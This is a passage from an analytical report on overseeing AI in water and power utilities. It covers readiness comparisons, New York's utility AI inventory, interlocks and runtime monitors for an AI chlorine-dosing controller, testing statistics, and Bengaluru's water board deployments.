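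Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation, verifying compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% of the countries, at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting what a deployed system may do. The same was true of arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Both matter for infrastructure, where, for example, a utility that hears about a pump controller's near miss in another city can check its own controllers for the same fault.

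The comparison shows almost nothing about income, because only three of the 24 countries are lower-income and a single unusual government can reverse the result for that group. Qiao and colleagues warn against treating the sample as a ranking or drawing conclusions about countries outside it. The comparison is more useful for showing that countries find it easier to set up institutions than to verify anything, even in a sample of mostly richer ones.

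Scoring from public information favours governments that publish a lot. It counts procedures that an agency has posted online but never used, and misses careful testing that a utility hasn't published. Most AI in water and power networks is conventional machine learning, which falls outside the definition of frontier AI, so a country could be well prepared for dangerous chatbots and agents while nobody checks its leak-detection models.

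### What New York's regulator does not know

Rich countries have more engineers and older regulators, but New York State's Public Service Commission still had no full list of the ways its utilities use AI. In September 2026, it ordered them to file a complete inventory of these uses, together with their policies and procedures for managing them. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) quotes the commission as saying that the extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear". The commission knew of some uses, such as predicting outages and analysing drone images of vegetation near power lines.

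New York's reporting requirement is only loosely an audit, because it begins with utilities describing their own AI use. The commission says it will then judge their procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), reports are due twice a year, the first within 60 days of the order, and must state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. Reporting how much authority each system has would be at least as useful as reporting which type of AI it uses.

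New York's self-reported inventory of AI use by state agencies is incomplete. Contract records show that both the State Police and the state's homeland security agency use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that only the homeland security agency's use appears in the inventory. The State Police are not listed at all, although other reports describe heavy investment in AI over the past decade. Journalists could find the gap because they had contracts to compare with the inventory. A utility regulator could make the same comparison using purchase records, with an accountant rather than a machine-learning specialist. This check would miss AI that arrives in an update to equipment the utility already owns.

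Santee Cooper, a state-owned power and water utility in South Carolina, plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes on their own, but it declined to tell journalists which ones, Utility Dive reports. Unlike journalists, New York's commission can order the utilities it regulates to answer such questions.

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but a broader survey is consistent with it. According to Utility Dive, the security firm Netwrix found in June 2026 that about three-quarters of organisations were not fully overseeing what AI accounts do in their systems, while 41% let AI agents reach sensitive data and perform vital tasks. Netwrix works in identity security,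 so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figures are for organisations in general rather than utilities.

### Testing a utility's records directly

The expert's remark suggests a test that would measure oversight capacity better than a questionnaire. An assessor could visit a utility and pick one action from the past month that followed from an AI system's output, such as starting a pump. The utility would have to produce the sensor readings the system received, the model version, its output, the command that reached the pump and the name of anyone who approved it. If the AI had been working through an engineer's login, the test would also reveal that the records attributed the action to the engineer.

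The assessor should then ask for the same records for a pump that a person started without AI. Existing surveys leave open whether a utility lacks the capacity to check AI in particular or to check anything, and this comparison would help answer that. If the utility can explain the manual start but not the AI's, better logging or a shared specialist might close the gap. If it can explain neither, it needs ordinary record-keeping first, because an AI specialist would have little to work with.

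Such visits cost more than sending out forms, though international auditors already make similar visits to national aviation regulators. Visits would reduce non-response if the regulator chose the utilities at random and had the legal power to enter. Even 20 visits in one country would give a more reliable picture of its city utilities than a single survey response from its capital.

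## Engineering limits on an AI controller and the upkeep they need

A utility that cannot work out why its AI started a pump can still limit what the AI is able to do. Engineers have long protected people from faulty controllers in this way, and many of these protections work even if nobody at the plant understands the controller. But the protections wear out, and a utility with few staff may not notice.

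Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a water treatment plant. Chlorine kills microbes, so too little leaves people exposed to infection, but far too much makes the water unfit to drink. The plant normally needs 1 to 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/L), with the most needed after storms wash dirt into the river. The AI reads the flow, temperature and cloudiness of the water and sets a new dose every 15 minutes.

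CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need. For chlorine dosing, an established option is a simple controller that adds chlorine in proportion to the flow and corrects the dose using a sensor at the outlet. The AI might do better by anticipating the effects of a storm. Even if the plant buys the AI, it should keep the simple controller as a fallback.

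### Restricting what the AI can command

The first step in bounded deployment is to limit the AI's authority. The chlorine AI only needs to set the dose, so it doesn't need permission to silence alarms, recalibrate sensors or change its own limits. Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also suggest granting authority in stages. The plant could treat the AI's doses as advice for one rainy season before letting the AI control the pump.

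Connections are harder to restrict. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI but gives it no lasting access. This works well when the AI only gives advice, because a person reads the recommendation and sets the dose. An AI on a vendor's server that sets the dose itself needs a path back into the plant. The utility can avoid needing that path by running the model on a computer at the plant, or it can build a path that accepts only a single number.

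Pipes and tanks, as well as software, can limit how far the damage from a mistake spreads. If a water plant has three equal treatment lines, the AI could control only one. If it mistakenly dosed that line at 8 mg/L while the other two stayed at 2 mg/L, the mixed water reaching the city would contain 4 mg/L.

### Hard limits on the dose

The local controller that drives the dosing pump can enforce limits whatever number the AI sends. It might keep the dose between 1 and 3 mg/L and limit any change to 0.3 mg/L in 15 minutes. If a misplaced decimal point turned 2.5 into 25, the dose would rise by only 0.3 mg/L in the first 15 minutes and would never exceed 3 mg/L.

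A small pump adds a physical limit on the dose, but that limit rises as the plant's flow falls. A pump that can deliver at most 4 mg/L at full flow can deliver 12 mg/L at night, when the flow drops to a third.

Limits also have drawbacks. With the limit on changes, raising the dose from 1 to 2.5 mg/L takes 75 minutes, which may be too slow in a sudden storm. Fixed limits also miss errors inside the permitted range, so a command for 1 mg/L passes every check even when the river needs 2.5 mg/L. If the city later adds a dirtier source that needs 4 mg/L, the old maximum will cause underdosing until somebody changes it.

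CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that operators can move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns, as their processes mature. A plant with few staff has good reason to keep the fixed thresholds, because a technician can read them off a screen and test them in minutes, whereas an anomaly detector may be another model that drifts.

### The interlock and its yearly test

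Limits inside the local controller fail if that controller fails, so an independent interlock needs its own chlorine sensor, wiring and power supply. If the chlorine at the outlet is too high, the interlock stops the dosing pump. If it is too low, the interlock has to close the valve to the city and let stored water meet demand. In a city whose reservoirs run nearly dry every evening, staff may then have only an hour or two to fix the problem.

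A stuck relay or a fouled sensor may cause no symptoms until the interlock has to act. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and they find it by testing. At the chlorine plant, a technician would put the interlock's sensor in a solution with too much chlorine and check that the pump stops, then put it in chlorine-free water and check that the valve closes.

The time between tests largely determines how reliable the interlock is. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and *T* the number of hours between tests. If λ*T* is small, the chance that the interlock has failed rises from close to zero just after a successful test to about λ*T* just before the next one. The average chance of failure when the plant needs it is therefore about λ*T*/2.

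Suppose λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or two failures per million hours. With yearly tests, *T* is 8,760 hours and the average is 0.0088. If tests lapse for five years, the average rises to 0.044. The table shows how often an unsafe command would get past the interlock.

| Time between tests | Average chance of interlock failure | If the AI sends one unsafe command a year | If it sends ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|
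| One year | 0.0088 | One gets through in about 114 years | One in about 11 years |
| Five years | 0.044 | One in about 23 years | One in about 2.3 years |

Skipping the tests makes the plant five times more dangerous, with no visible change in the control room. Drift in the AI can multiply the danger again by producing more unsafe commands. These are averages, and the failures may come in clusters, because a broken interlock that nobody notices will let through one unsafe command after another.

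The calculation assumes that each test finds every fault and that the interlock fails independently of everything else. River sediment could foul both the interlock's sensor and the simple controller's. Heat and frequent power cuts could make λ higher than the manufacturer's figure. Maintenance can also introduce new faults, as it has in railway interlocking.

### Handing control to the simple controller

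An interlock protects the public by interrupting the service. A runtime monitor, software that checks the AI as it runs, can act earlier and keep the water flowing by handing control to the simple controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to set thresholds for this kind of handover. The chlorine plant might switch controllers when sensor data stop arriving, when chlorine at the outlet leaves its target range, or when the AI's dose differs from the simple controller's by more than 1 mg/L.

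Comparing the doses is especially useful because chlorine moves slowly through a plant. If treated water takes 30 minutes to reach the outlet sensor, the tank already holds half an hour's worth of badly treated water when the sensor detects a wrong dose. The comparison can catch the error before the pump acts on it.

Thapa and colleagues argue that operators should judge detection by the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, including the time people take to read an alarm, understand it and get permission to act. If a lone night operator takes 45 minutes to do this after the outlet sensor raises the alarm, the plant will have produced 75 minutes' worth of badly treated water, however accurate the alarm was.

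Thapa and colleagues also describe a more ambitious monitor, a "runtime assurance envelope". It would specify what the AI may observe and change, which conditions must always hold, how much uncertainty should trigger human involvement, and which fallback states are safe. They leave it to future research and note that many runtime assurance tools are still prototypes. A contractor could program the chlorine plant's three switching rules today, though they are much cruder.

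### Simulator tests with and without limits

*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated pumps that fill rooftop water tanks, using a year of data for 20 buildings. The learned controller chose how much to pump each hour to reduce energy costs and carbon emissions while keeping the tank about half full. The study compared this controller with versions that had a safety limit.

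To enforce the limit, a computer keeps a running total of risk, which grows when the tank's level moves away from half full or the pumps draw a lot of power. It also calculates the total that a trusted simple controller would have reached. The learned controller runs unrestricted only while its total stays below a fixed multiple of the simple controller's, such as 1.4 or 1.8.

| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst-case risk score | Worst-case risk score with altered demand |
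|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted simple controller | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned controller, no limit | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Learned controller, limit of 1.4 | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Learned controller, limit of 1.8 | $6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |
| Planning controller with a neural-network forecast | $7,008 | 6.19 | 41.2 |

The risk scores are useful only for comparing controllers, since they are not probabilities of an accident. Without a limit, the learned controller cut energy costs by 16% but tripled the worst-case risk. The stricter limit removed most of that increase, leaving the risk about a third higher than the simple controller's, but it also reduced the savings to 6%.

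The controller that scored worst under altered demand was one many engineers would call conventional. It uses a standard planning method that looks four hours ahead, but relies on a neural network to forecast demand. A utility that lists only its "AI controllers" could overlook a system like this.

Yang and colleagues also prove that averaging the outputs of a learned controller and a trusted one cannot guarantee safety. At the chlorine plant, for example, if the AI sets the dose at 20 mg/L and the simple controller sets it at 2 mg/L, the average is 11 mg/L, which is still far too much.

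The demand data came from university buildings, with random noise added. Demand in a growing city climbs steadily instead, so the size of these effects may be different there.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a similar idea on a small simulated transmission grid. A "shield" simulates each action the learned controller proposes and rejects any that would overload a line. Over 30 runs of up to 200 steps, the controller kept the grid working for an average of 164 steps without the shield and 188 with it.

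In Malik's tests, random actions that had passed a safety check lasted only 102 steps on average, which counts against his argument that the shield enforces safety however good or bad the learned controller is. A shield that looks only one step ahead can approve a series of actions that are each acceptable but leave the grid with no safe move. When Malik forced a line out of service, the unshielded controller failed within 50 steps on average. The shield improved survival but rejected many actions. A two-level design, in which the learned part chose broader goals and the shield checked the resulting actions, survived the full run with few rejections.

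A shield also needs an accurate picture of the system it protects. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), simulated learners on two navigation tasks had no safety violations with a valid filter. An error-prone filter reduced violations compared with no filter but did not eliminate them. A monitor at the chlorine plant could make similar errors if it used last year's estimate of how fast chlorine breaks down in the river water.

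Utilities could use a count of rejected actions, like Malik's, as an inexpensive warning sign. The plant's local controller could record how often it trims the AI's dose. If the count rises from five a week to fifty, the AI or a sensor has probably changed, and staff can investigate before anybody is harmed, even if they don't understand the model.

### People as supervisors and as the backup

CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to limit AI control of equipment that has no "human in the loop". A person who had to approve every chlorine dose would give 96 approvals a day, and would probably soon give them without looking.

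Experiments support this worry. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Students with the aid were more likely than those without it to miss events that the aid failed to flag. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. The participants were not experienced plant operators, but an operator on a night shift also has other work to do and may have watched the AI perform well for months.

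The chlorine plant could require the operator's approval only when the AI proposes a dose outside the usual range, perhaps a few times a week. The operator could test the water by hand and write down a dose before seeing the AI's figure. This takes longer, but the operator's answer can then be a real check on the AI's.

Manual fallback needs practice as well as equipment. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away routine work and leaves operators with the hardest part, which is taking over when something unusual goes wrong. Without that routine work, they lose the skills they need in an emergency. She concluded that highly successful automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators rarely get to practise.

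To take over at the chlorine plant, staff measure chlorine with a hand kit, calculate the dose and adjust the pump. If they run the plant by hand for one shift a month, each member of a team of eight will practise once or twice a year. Some of those shifts should fall in the storm season, when the job is hardest.

*Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that a coordinated attack in the summer of 2026 led some US utilities to issue boil-water notices and switch to manual operation. A Michigan township that was attacked lost remote monitoring but kept its water and sewer services running, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*. The attacks hit ordinary control equipment, but a utility that had handed its work to an AI would need the same manual skills.

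### What a clean test record can prove

A vendor might offer months of faultless operation as evidence that its AI needs few of these protections. Suppose it claims that the AI sends fewer than one unsafe dose per 10,000 hours, or about one in 14 months. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000 hours, the chance of seeing no unsafe dose in *t* hours would be *e*^(−*t*/10,000), which falls to 5% at about 30,000 hours. The plant would therefore have to run for almost three and a half years without an unsafe dose to support the claim with 95% confidence.

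The calculation also holds only if conditions stay the same. A new water source, a replacement sensor or a retrained model can make the earlier hours poor evidence about later ones. In a fast-growing city, the plant may never have three and a half years of stable conditions.

Ten plants with the same AI could collect 30,000 hours in about four months. If those months all fell in the dry season, however, they would provide little evidence of how the AI handles storms. Simulated tests can add many more hours, including storms, but they cover only the conditions somebody thought to include.

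An interlock improves safety far more than extra testing can. If the AI actually sends one unsafe dose per 10,000 hours, a yearly-tested interlock with a 0.0088 chance of failure would let one through about once every 130 years. Demonstrating that level of safety by running the AI alone would take about 390 years without a failure.

### Fifty-nine checks a month

Tests before launch cannot detect drift that begins later. The World Bank recommends re-checking a random sample of an AI system's decisions, and the sample can be fairly small. If 5% of the doses an AI sets at a water plant are wrong, a random sample of 59 doses has about a 95% chance of including at least one error, because the chance that all 59 are correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

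The plant could pick 59 random times each month, about two a day, and have the operator on duty test the water by hand when the water dosed at each of those times reaches the outlet. At ten minutes a test, this takes about ten hours a month. A check against the plant's own sensor would miss a fault in that sensor, so the test has to be done by hand. The random times have to include nights and holidays, when staff will be most tempted to skip the tests.

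One error is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that 5% of the doses are wrong. The check is also much more likely to miss rarer errors. If only 1% of the doses are wrong, 59 tests have a 45% chance of finding one, and the plant would need 299 tests to raise that chance to 95%.

Random tests can also miss errors that cluster. If the AI fails only during one 12-hour storm in the month, there is a 37% chance that none of the random tests falls within it. The plant should therefore test during every storm as well.

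### Remote access and cyberattacks

A vendor usually wants remote access so that it can update the model and fix faults. A small utility may want this too, because it has nobody else to call. But a permanent connection gives an attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems a route into the plant.

AI has made attacks easier to carry out. According to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), attackers have used AI against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October 2026. The FBI directs its advice particularly at organisations with internet-exposed applications and with partner or supplier systems. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because of a presidential executive order, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

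Many water systems were exposed to hackers before they had any AI. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that hackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems in July 2026 and disrupted some of them. They targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run local control loops. CISA has urged utilities to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*.

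The local controller at the chlorine plant is one of these computers, and it holds the dose limits. An attacker who controls only the AI has to work within those limits, but one who reaches the local controller can remove them. The interlock should therefore have no network connection, so that changing its settings requires a visit to the plant.

The utility can also put a physical switch on the vendor's connection and turn it on only while a staff member is present. This costs very little, but the vendor can't fix a fault at 3 a.m. unless somebody is there. That is acceptable if the simple controller can run the plant until morning.

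Thapa and colleagues warn that one compromised model or update can affect every operator that depends on it. If 20 plants use the same AI to control chlorine, their operators could install each update at one plant first and wait a few weeks before installing it at the others. The delay would also give them time to notice ordinary mistakes in the update.

### What a thinly staffed utility could keep up

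CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance for infrastructure operators in general, with contributions from security companies such as Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that operators with fewer resources will need help from abroad to use AI securely. A small chlorine plant can realistically meet some of the demands in the guidance and the review, but it lacks the staff for others.

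| Demand | Version for the chlorine plant | Could a thinly staffed utility do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe operating bounds | Limits on the dose and on how fast it changes | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Fallback without AI | The simple controller and a monthly manual shift | Yes, if managers protect the time |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | Automatic storage on the plant's own computer | Yes, but staff could read only a sample |
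| Human involvement in decisions | Approval of doses outside the usual range | Yes, but not approval of every dose |
| Testing on realistic equipment before live use | A copy of the pump and local controller | Only by sharing one with other utilities |
| Regular attempts to attack the AI system | Specialists try to manipulate its data and outputs | Only with outside specialists |
| Tracing where models and updates come from | A list of components from the vendor | It could demand the list but not verify it |

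The routine work would take about 280 hours a year, or roughly a sixth of one full-time job. This assumes 10 hours a month for the random tests, 8 hours a month for the manual shift, an hour a week for sensor cleaning, and a day each per year for the interlock test and the review of limits. Operators and technicians can do most of this work, so these protections need few of the specialists that poorer cities lack.

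Funding that work every year may be harder than buying the equipment, because a single grant could buy an interlock but would not pay a technician to test it years later. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that the attacks on US water systems have increased support for both stricter oversight and more funding for utilities.

The plant can reduce the danger of a lapse by making the AI's authority expire. The local controller could store the date of the last interlock test and switch back to the simple controller if 13 months pass without a new one. Staff could enter a false date, so the regulator might keep the code that renews the AI's authority and have its inspector enter it after watching the test. If the regulator had no one to send, the plant would lose the benefits of the AI until the next visit, but it would still have a working chlorine controller.

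## Reports on AI already running water, power and traffic systems

Interlocks and dose limits matter most where an AI system can command equipment, which it can't do in many of the deployments that cities and vendors publicise. Bengaluru's water board is a good example because there are two very different records of its systems. The board has announced AI for pumps, leaks and demand forecasts in a series of press statements, and consultants for JICA, Japan's aid agency, interviewed its engineers in July and October 2025 about what the software does.

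JICA's *Data Collection Survey on Enhancement of DX Utilization* (2026) gives the consultants' findings, and JICA's *Appendix 6-3* contains the interview minutes. JICA finances the board's new command centre and may support more projects, so it isn't neutral. But the minutes record wrong maps, a failed trial and unfinished work, which neither side had much reason to invent.

The board's service area has grown from 245 to 775 square kilometres. Retirements and a hiring freeze have cut its staff from 5,000 to 3,000, of whom about five are computer science professionals. An engineer in the IT section told JICA that relying on outsourced IT staff had weakened accountability. Several departments run IT projects without consulting the IT section, so the section may not know about all the AI the board uses.

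### Pump monitoring and the Rs 40 crore saving

The board's best-known AI product is iPUMPNET, which monitors pumps. A pump's efficiency is the share of its electrical power that goes into lifting water:

η = ρ*gQH*/*P*

Here ρ is the density of water, *g* is gravity, *Q* is the flow, *H* is the height the pump lifts the water and *P* is the electrical power it draws. A worn pump may keep delivering water as its efficiency falls, so staff may not notice until someone studies the electricity bill. Software that tracks flow, pressure and power can detect the decline much earlier.

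Jain reports in *BWSSB Implements AI-Based ‘IPUMPNET’ Across 78 Pumping Stations* that the system found several pumps drawing far more power than they should, and that the board began to replace them. The vendor's contract is worth Rs 80 million (about $1 million) and includes assessing the pumps and recommending improvements, according to World Pumps' *India's Pump Academy wins pumping station optimization project in Bengaluru*. These accounts don't describe the software starting or stopping pumps. It appears to provide information and advice, so a mistake would probably waste money without cutting off anyone's water.

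The board values the saving at over Rs 40 crore (Rs 400 million) a year, but it is less clear whether it has saved this money yet. The saving is "expected" in both the press statement reported in Jain's *Karnataka Betting Big on AI-Driven Water Governance* and the vendor's own announcement, Water Today's *iPUMPNET Wins National Startup Award 2026 for Bootstrap Innovation*. However, Ram Prasath Manohar, then the board's chairman, told a summit in New Delhi that the board had "achieved" savings of this size, according to Deccan Herald. He credited AI at sewage works as well as pumping stations. Jain reports that he told the board's own summit that AI had "identified" nearly Rs 42 crore of avoidable spending.

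These are three different claims. Software can identify a saving, but the board achieves it only after buying a better pump, installing it and running it for a year.

The number of sites is also uncertain. The press statement refers to 78 pumping stations in one place and 78 "high-capacity pumping units" in another. World Pumps names stations at only three sites, so 78 is more likely the number of pumps, unless later contracts added stations.

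A rough calculation suggests the board's saving is plausible if nearly all 78 pumps are large and in poor condition, but much less so if only "several" are. Suppose a pump lifts 1,000 cubic metres an hour by 100 metres, which takes about 273 kilowatts of useful power. The pump draws 341 kilowatts at 80% efficiency and 419 at 65%. If it runs 8,000 hours a year and electricity costs Rs 7 per kilowatt-hour, the lower efficiency adds about Rs 4.4 million a year to the electricity bill. The board's figure works out to Rs 5.1 million for each of the 78 pumps.

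None of the accounts gives a baseline. The board's total electricity bill would be a poor one, because it could rise even if every pump became more efficient. A recent project, Cauvery Stage V, added up to 775 million litres a day that pumps must lift to the city. It would be better to measure the electricity each pump needs to lift a cubic metre of water by one metre, before and after the pump is replaced.

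Even a well-measured saving wouldn't all be due to AI. A technician with a portable flow meter and a power meter can also find a worn pump, and most of the saving comes from replacing it. The main advantage of continuous monitoring is that it finds the fault sooner. If yearly inspections find a worn pump six months late on average, immediate detection would save about Rs 2.2 million per fault in the example above.

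### A command centre that watches the network

In April 2026, the Bengaluru Water Supply and Sewerage Board announced that a command centre for the city's water and sewerage was ready to open. NewKerala's *Bengaluru to Launch Asia's Largest Smart Water Command Centre* (2026) reports an official statement that the centre uses AI to forecast demand in different areas and to detect leaks immediately. ThePrint's *BWSSB chief inspects Integrated Water and Sewerage Management Centre ahead of inauguration* also describes it as fully ready. A week later, the centre had not yet been inaugurated, according to Elets CIO's *Bengaluru Water Supply and Sewerage Board Deploys AI-Powered SCADA Centre* (2026).

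In July 2025, the engineers had described a more modest project to JICA, focused on monitoring and data analysis "and not on control". They were only considering using AI to detect losses, after the rest of the work was complete, and the contractor had AI software that the board could buy later. JICA still listed demand forecasting as a proposal in February 2026. The board may have added the AI in the following two months, or the April statement may have described plans as if they were working features.

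"Immediately" is also an overstatement, because most of the centre's instruments send data every 15 minutes, and battery-powered ones send it less often. That is fast enough to notice a burst main, but staff still have to find the pipe and close a valve. In July 2025, staff passed on alarms by telephone and WhatsApp while the contractor worked on automatic notifications.

People operate the valves in the distribution network by hand, typically at about 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. One small district of five square kilometres has more than 25 valves. At that density, the whole 800-square-kilometre network would have about 4,000. To control them remotely, the board would have to fit each valve with a motor and a reliable power supply, in places where thieves can reach the equipment. It would also have to find the valves, since pipes and valves are not always where the digital maps show them.

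JICA scored automatic valve control at 2.3 out of 3 for likely impact but 1.5 for feasibility. Keeping a proper equipment register scored 1.7 for impact and 2.8 for feasibility. The register alone would improve the service less, but engineers need to know what equipment they have before a computer can operate it safely.

Because workers operate the valves by hand, an AI that underestimates a district's demand can't close that district's valve. But its forecast can still mislead the engineer who draws up the valve schedule, and a bad schedule would quickly hurt residents who receive water for about three hours on alternate days. The valve operators are also the city's fallback, and the board would lose them if it automated the valves and didn't replace those who retired.

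The board plans two pilots, each lasting three or four months, in which staff would schedule and operate valves remotely. The pilots would miss most seasonal changes in demand. They could show whether the motors and radio links work, but they would show little about drift in an AI system that later took over the schedule.

### Simple rules with the most authority

The systems in Bengaluru that act on their own are much simpler. The board has about 16,000 public borewells and has begun fitting some with devices that stop the pump if it is overloaded, underloaded or running dry, which requires only fixed thresholds. Staff can also switch these pumps on and off through a web page.

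The board's chief engineer told JICA that the board had two AI applications, the borewell project and Kaveri on Wheels, a service for booking water tankers. Five days later, an engineer in the IT section explained that the tanker service assigns orders automatically but without AI. It picks a tanker by distance and availability, and the filling point shuts off after dispensing the right volume. An inventory limited to "AI" could therefore include or omit the same system, depending on who filled in the form.

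| System in Bengaluru | What it may command | Who pays | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump monitoring | Nothing, as far as the accounts show | The water board | Over Rs 40 crore a year, without a baseline |
| Command centre | Nothing in the distribution network | JICA finances it | None |
| Borewell devices | Stops pumps, and lets staff switch them remotely | The water board | None |
| Tanker service | Assigns tankers, fills them and shuts off | The water board | 8,869 orders in about two and a half months |
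| Leak-detection pilot of July 2026 | Nothing, since it sends alerts | A company's award fund | None yet |

A fault in the borewell software could stop hundreds of pumps, whereas a fault in the pump-monitoring AI would produce a bad recommendation.

### Water losses before and after AI

Non-revenue water is water that a utility supplies but doesn't get paid for, because of leaks, theft or faulty meters. Bengaluru loses over a quarter of its supply this way, though estimates of the exact share vary.

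| Period or area | Non-revenue water | Source |
|---|---|---|
| City, 2007 | 51% | The Hans India |
| City, 2024 | 27% | The Hans India |
| City, after Cauvery Stage V opened | About 30% (estimate) | The Hans India |
| City, May 2026 | Nearly 28% | Elets CIO |
| City, 2026, according to the chairman | 26.5% | Jain |
| Areas of three JICA-funded projects | 49% before, 23% after | JICA |

The Hans India's *Water Board ‘taps’ AI to curb massive water leakage* reports that the board was still exploring the use of AI to reduce leaks after losses had risen to about 30%. Earlier, between 2019 and 2023, contractors completed the three JICA-funded projects, replacing 635 of 3,894 kilometres of pipe, installing flow meters and dividing the network into districts. Losses in the project areas fell by more than half.

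Another contractor is now replacing every pipe in 26 districts, and losses are already below 10% in 22 of them. The board can reduce this contractor's payment if losses stay above 10%. None of the reports on the board's AI projects mentions a similar condition.

At the 2026 summit, the chairman said that cutting losses from over 50% to 26.5% saved nearly 200 million litres a day. A fall of 23.5 percentage points would save that much if the city supplied about 850 million litres a day. Two of the board's treatment plants alone can treat 1,320 million litres a day, and 23.5% of that is 310 million. He may have been referring to an earlier year or to only part of the city. Nobody outside the board can check the figure without knowing the total supply and the year.

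City-wide losses are also a poor measure of whether AI finds leaks, because they can rise or fall for other reasons. A hole that loses 10 litres a minute while the pipe is under pressure wastes 1,800 litres during a three-hour supply and 14,400 litres during a full day, so losses from the same holes would rise if the board supplied water for longer. Adding new districts also raises losses, and engineers blame connection and testing work in the Stage V areas for the recent increase.

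The board has tried several ways of finding leaks. One pilot places sensors in the ground about every 200 metres along roughly a kilometre of vulnerable pipe. In November 2025 the state government launched a robot programme that reports suspected leaks on a dashboard for staff to act on, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Blue Force and Robotic Technology Deployment Programme inaugurated to address water leakages*. Manohar called the robots a "game-changer" in reducing leakage, but the published city-wide figures show no clear fall in leakage since 2024.

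The newest pilot began in July 2026 in the south of the city. Deccan Chronicle's *BWSSB Takes To AI, Robotics For Water Leaks Detection* (2026) reports that it will last a year and a half and cost the board nothing, because an award from Titan, an Indian company, pays for it. Free pilots can make a city dependent on one vendor, but this one also gives the board time to arrange a fair test. The board could randomly assign 100 of 200 pipe sections to the AI and robots, and leave the other 100 to crews using their normal methods. After a year, it could compare the number of real leaks found in each group and the number of holes dug to find them.

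### Audits of the board and its neighbours

No one appears to have published an independent evaluation of the pump saving or the AI leak projects. The JICA survey assessed how digital the board was and proposed improvements, but it did not measure the AI's results. In October 2025, the survey team was still using some old performance figures, partly from unofficial sources, because the board had not supplied current ones.

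State auditors have been examining the board more generally. *Perfomance Audit of BWSSB* (2026), a schedule from the Accountant General (Audit-I), Karnataka, assigns a small team to a performance audit from April 2025 to March 2026. It does not mention AI, and the audit report does not appear to be public yet. If the auditors have looked at electricity spending, they may already have the bills and pumping records needed to check the Rs 40 crore figure.

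A report by India's national auditor, the CAG, includes seven pages on the Bangalore electricity company's distribution automation system. Such auditors can compare what a utility bought with what it uses, and can ask for contracts and bills that journalists rarely see. Most of this work requires accounting and ordinary engineering skills. Such an audit would find an AI product that nobody used, but might miss one that gave subtly bad advice.

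### A small utility and a strong one

JICA also surveyed the water utility of Siem Reap, a much smaller city in Cambodia. Its oldest treatment works has 16 wells, but the control system covers only eight of them, because the utility added the rest after installing the system. Two of the five sand filters do not appear on the screens for the same reason. Some sensors are faulty or uncalibrated, and the automatic warnings about water quality don't work properly. The terminals have broken down, so only one operator at a time can log in remotely. The vendor has left Cambodia and no longer provides support.

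Siem Reap's problems involve ordinary SCADA, but all of them would affect an AI system too. A model trained on these data would have information from only half the wells, and it might mistake sensor drift for a change in the water. Staff set the chlorine dose by hand at the plant, so the water supply does not depend on the SCADA screens. If an AI had been setting the dose when the vendor left, the utility would have had to keep running software nobody could repair or return to manual dosing.

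The utility's managers would like to run two of the works remotely from the third, partly because they would need fewer staff, but they worry that the communication link might fail. If it did, the remotely operated works would need people nearby as a fallback, and those are the staff the utility hopes to do without.

K-water, South Korea's national water corporation, has gone much further with AI than Bengaluru or Siem Reap. At its automated treatment plants, AI adjusts the treatment process itself, including the chemicals (closed-loop control). But K-water also has its own research institute and many experienced engineers, and it can compare plants, retrain models and keep operating if a supplier disappears. Its experience shows that AI can run a treatment plant when the operator is capable, but offers little guidance for Siem Reap, where the utility has struggled to keep ordinary screens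 working.

### Forecasts and theft detection in Indian electricity

Indian electricity distributors use AI mainly to forecast demand and to find losses. The forecasts help them decide how much power to buy for each 15 minutes of the next day. If a forecast is too low, the distributor has to buy expensive power at short notice, draw more than its schedule allows and pay a penalty, or cut off some customers. Control room staff usually make that choice, so the forecast is advisory, but a bad one can leave them with no good options.

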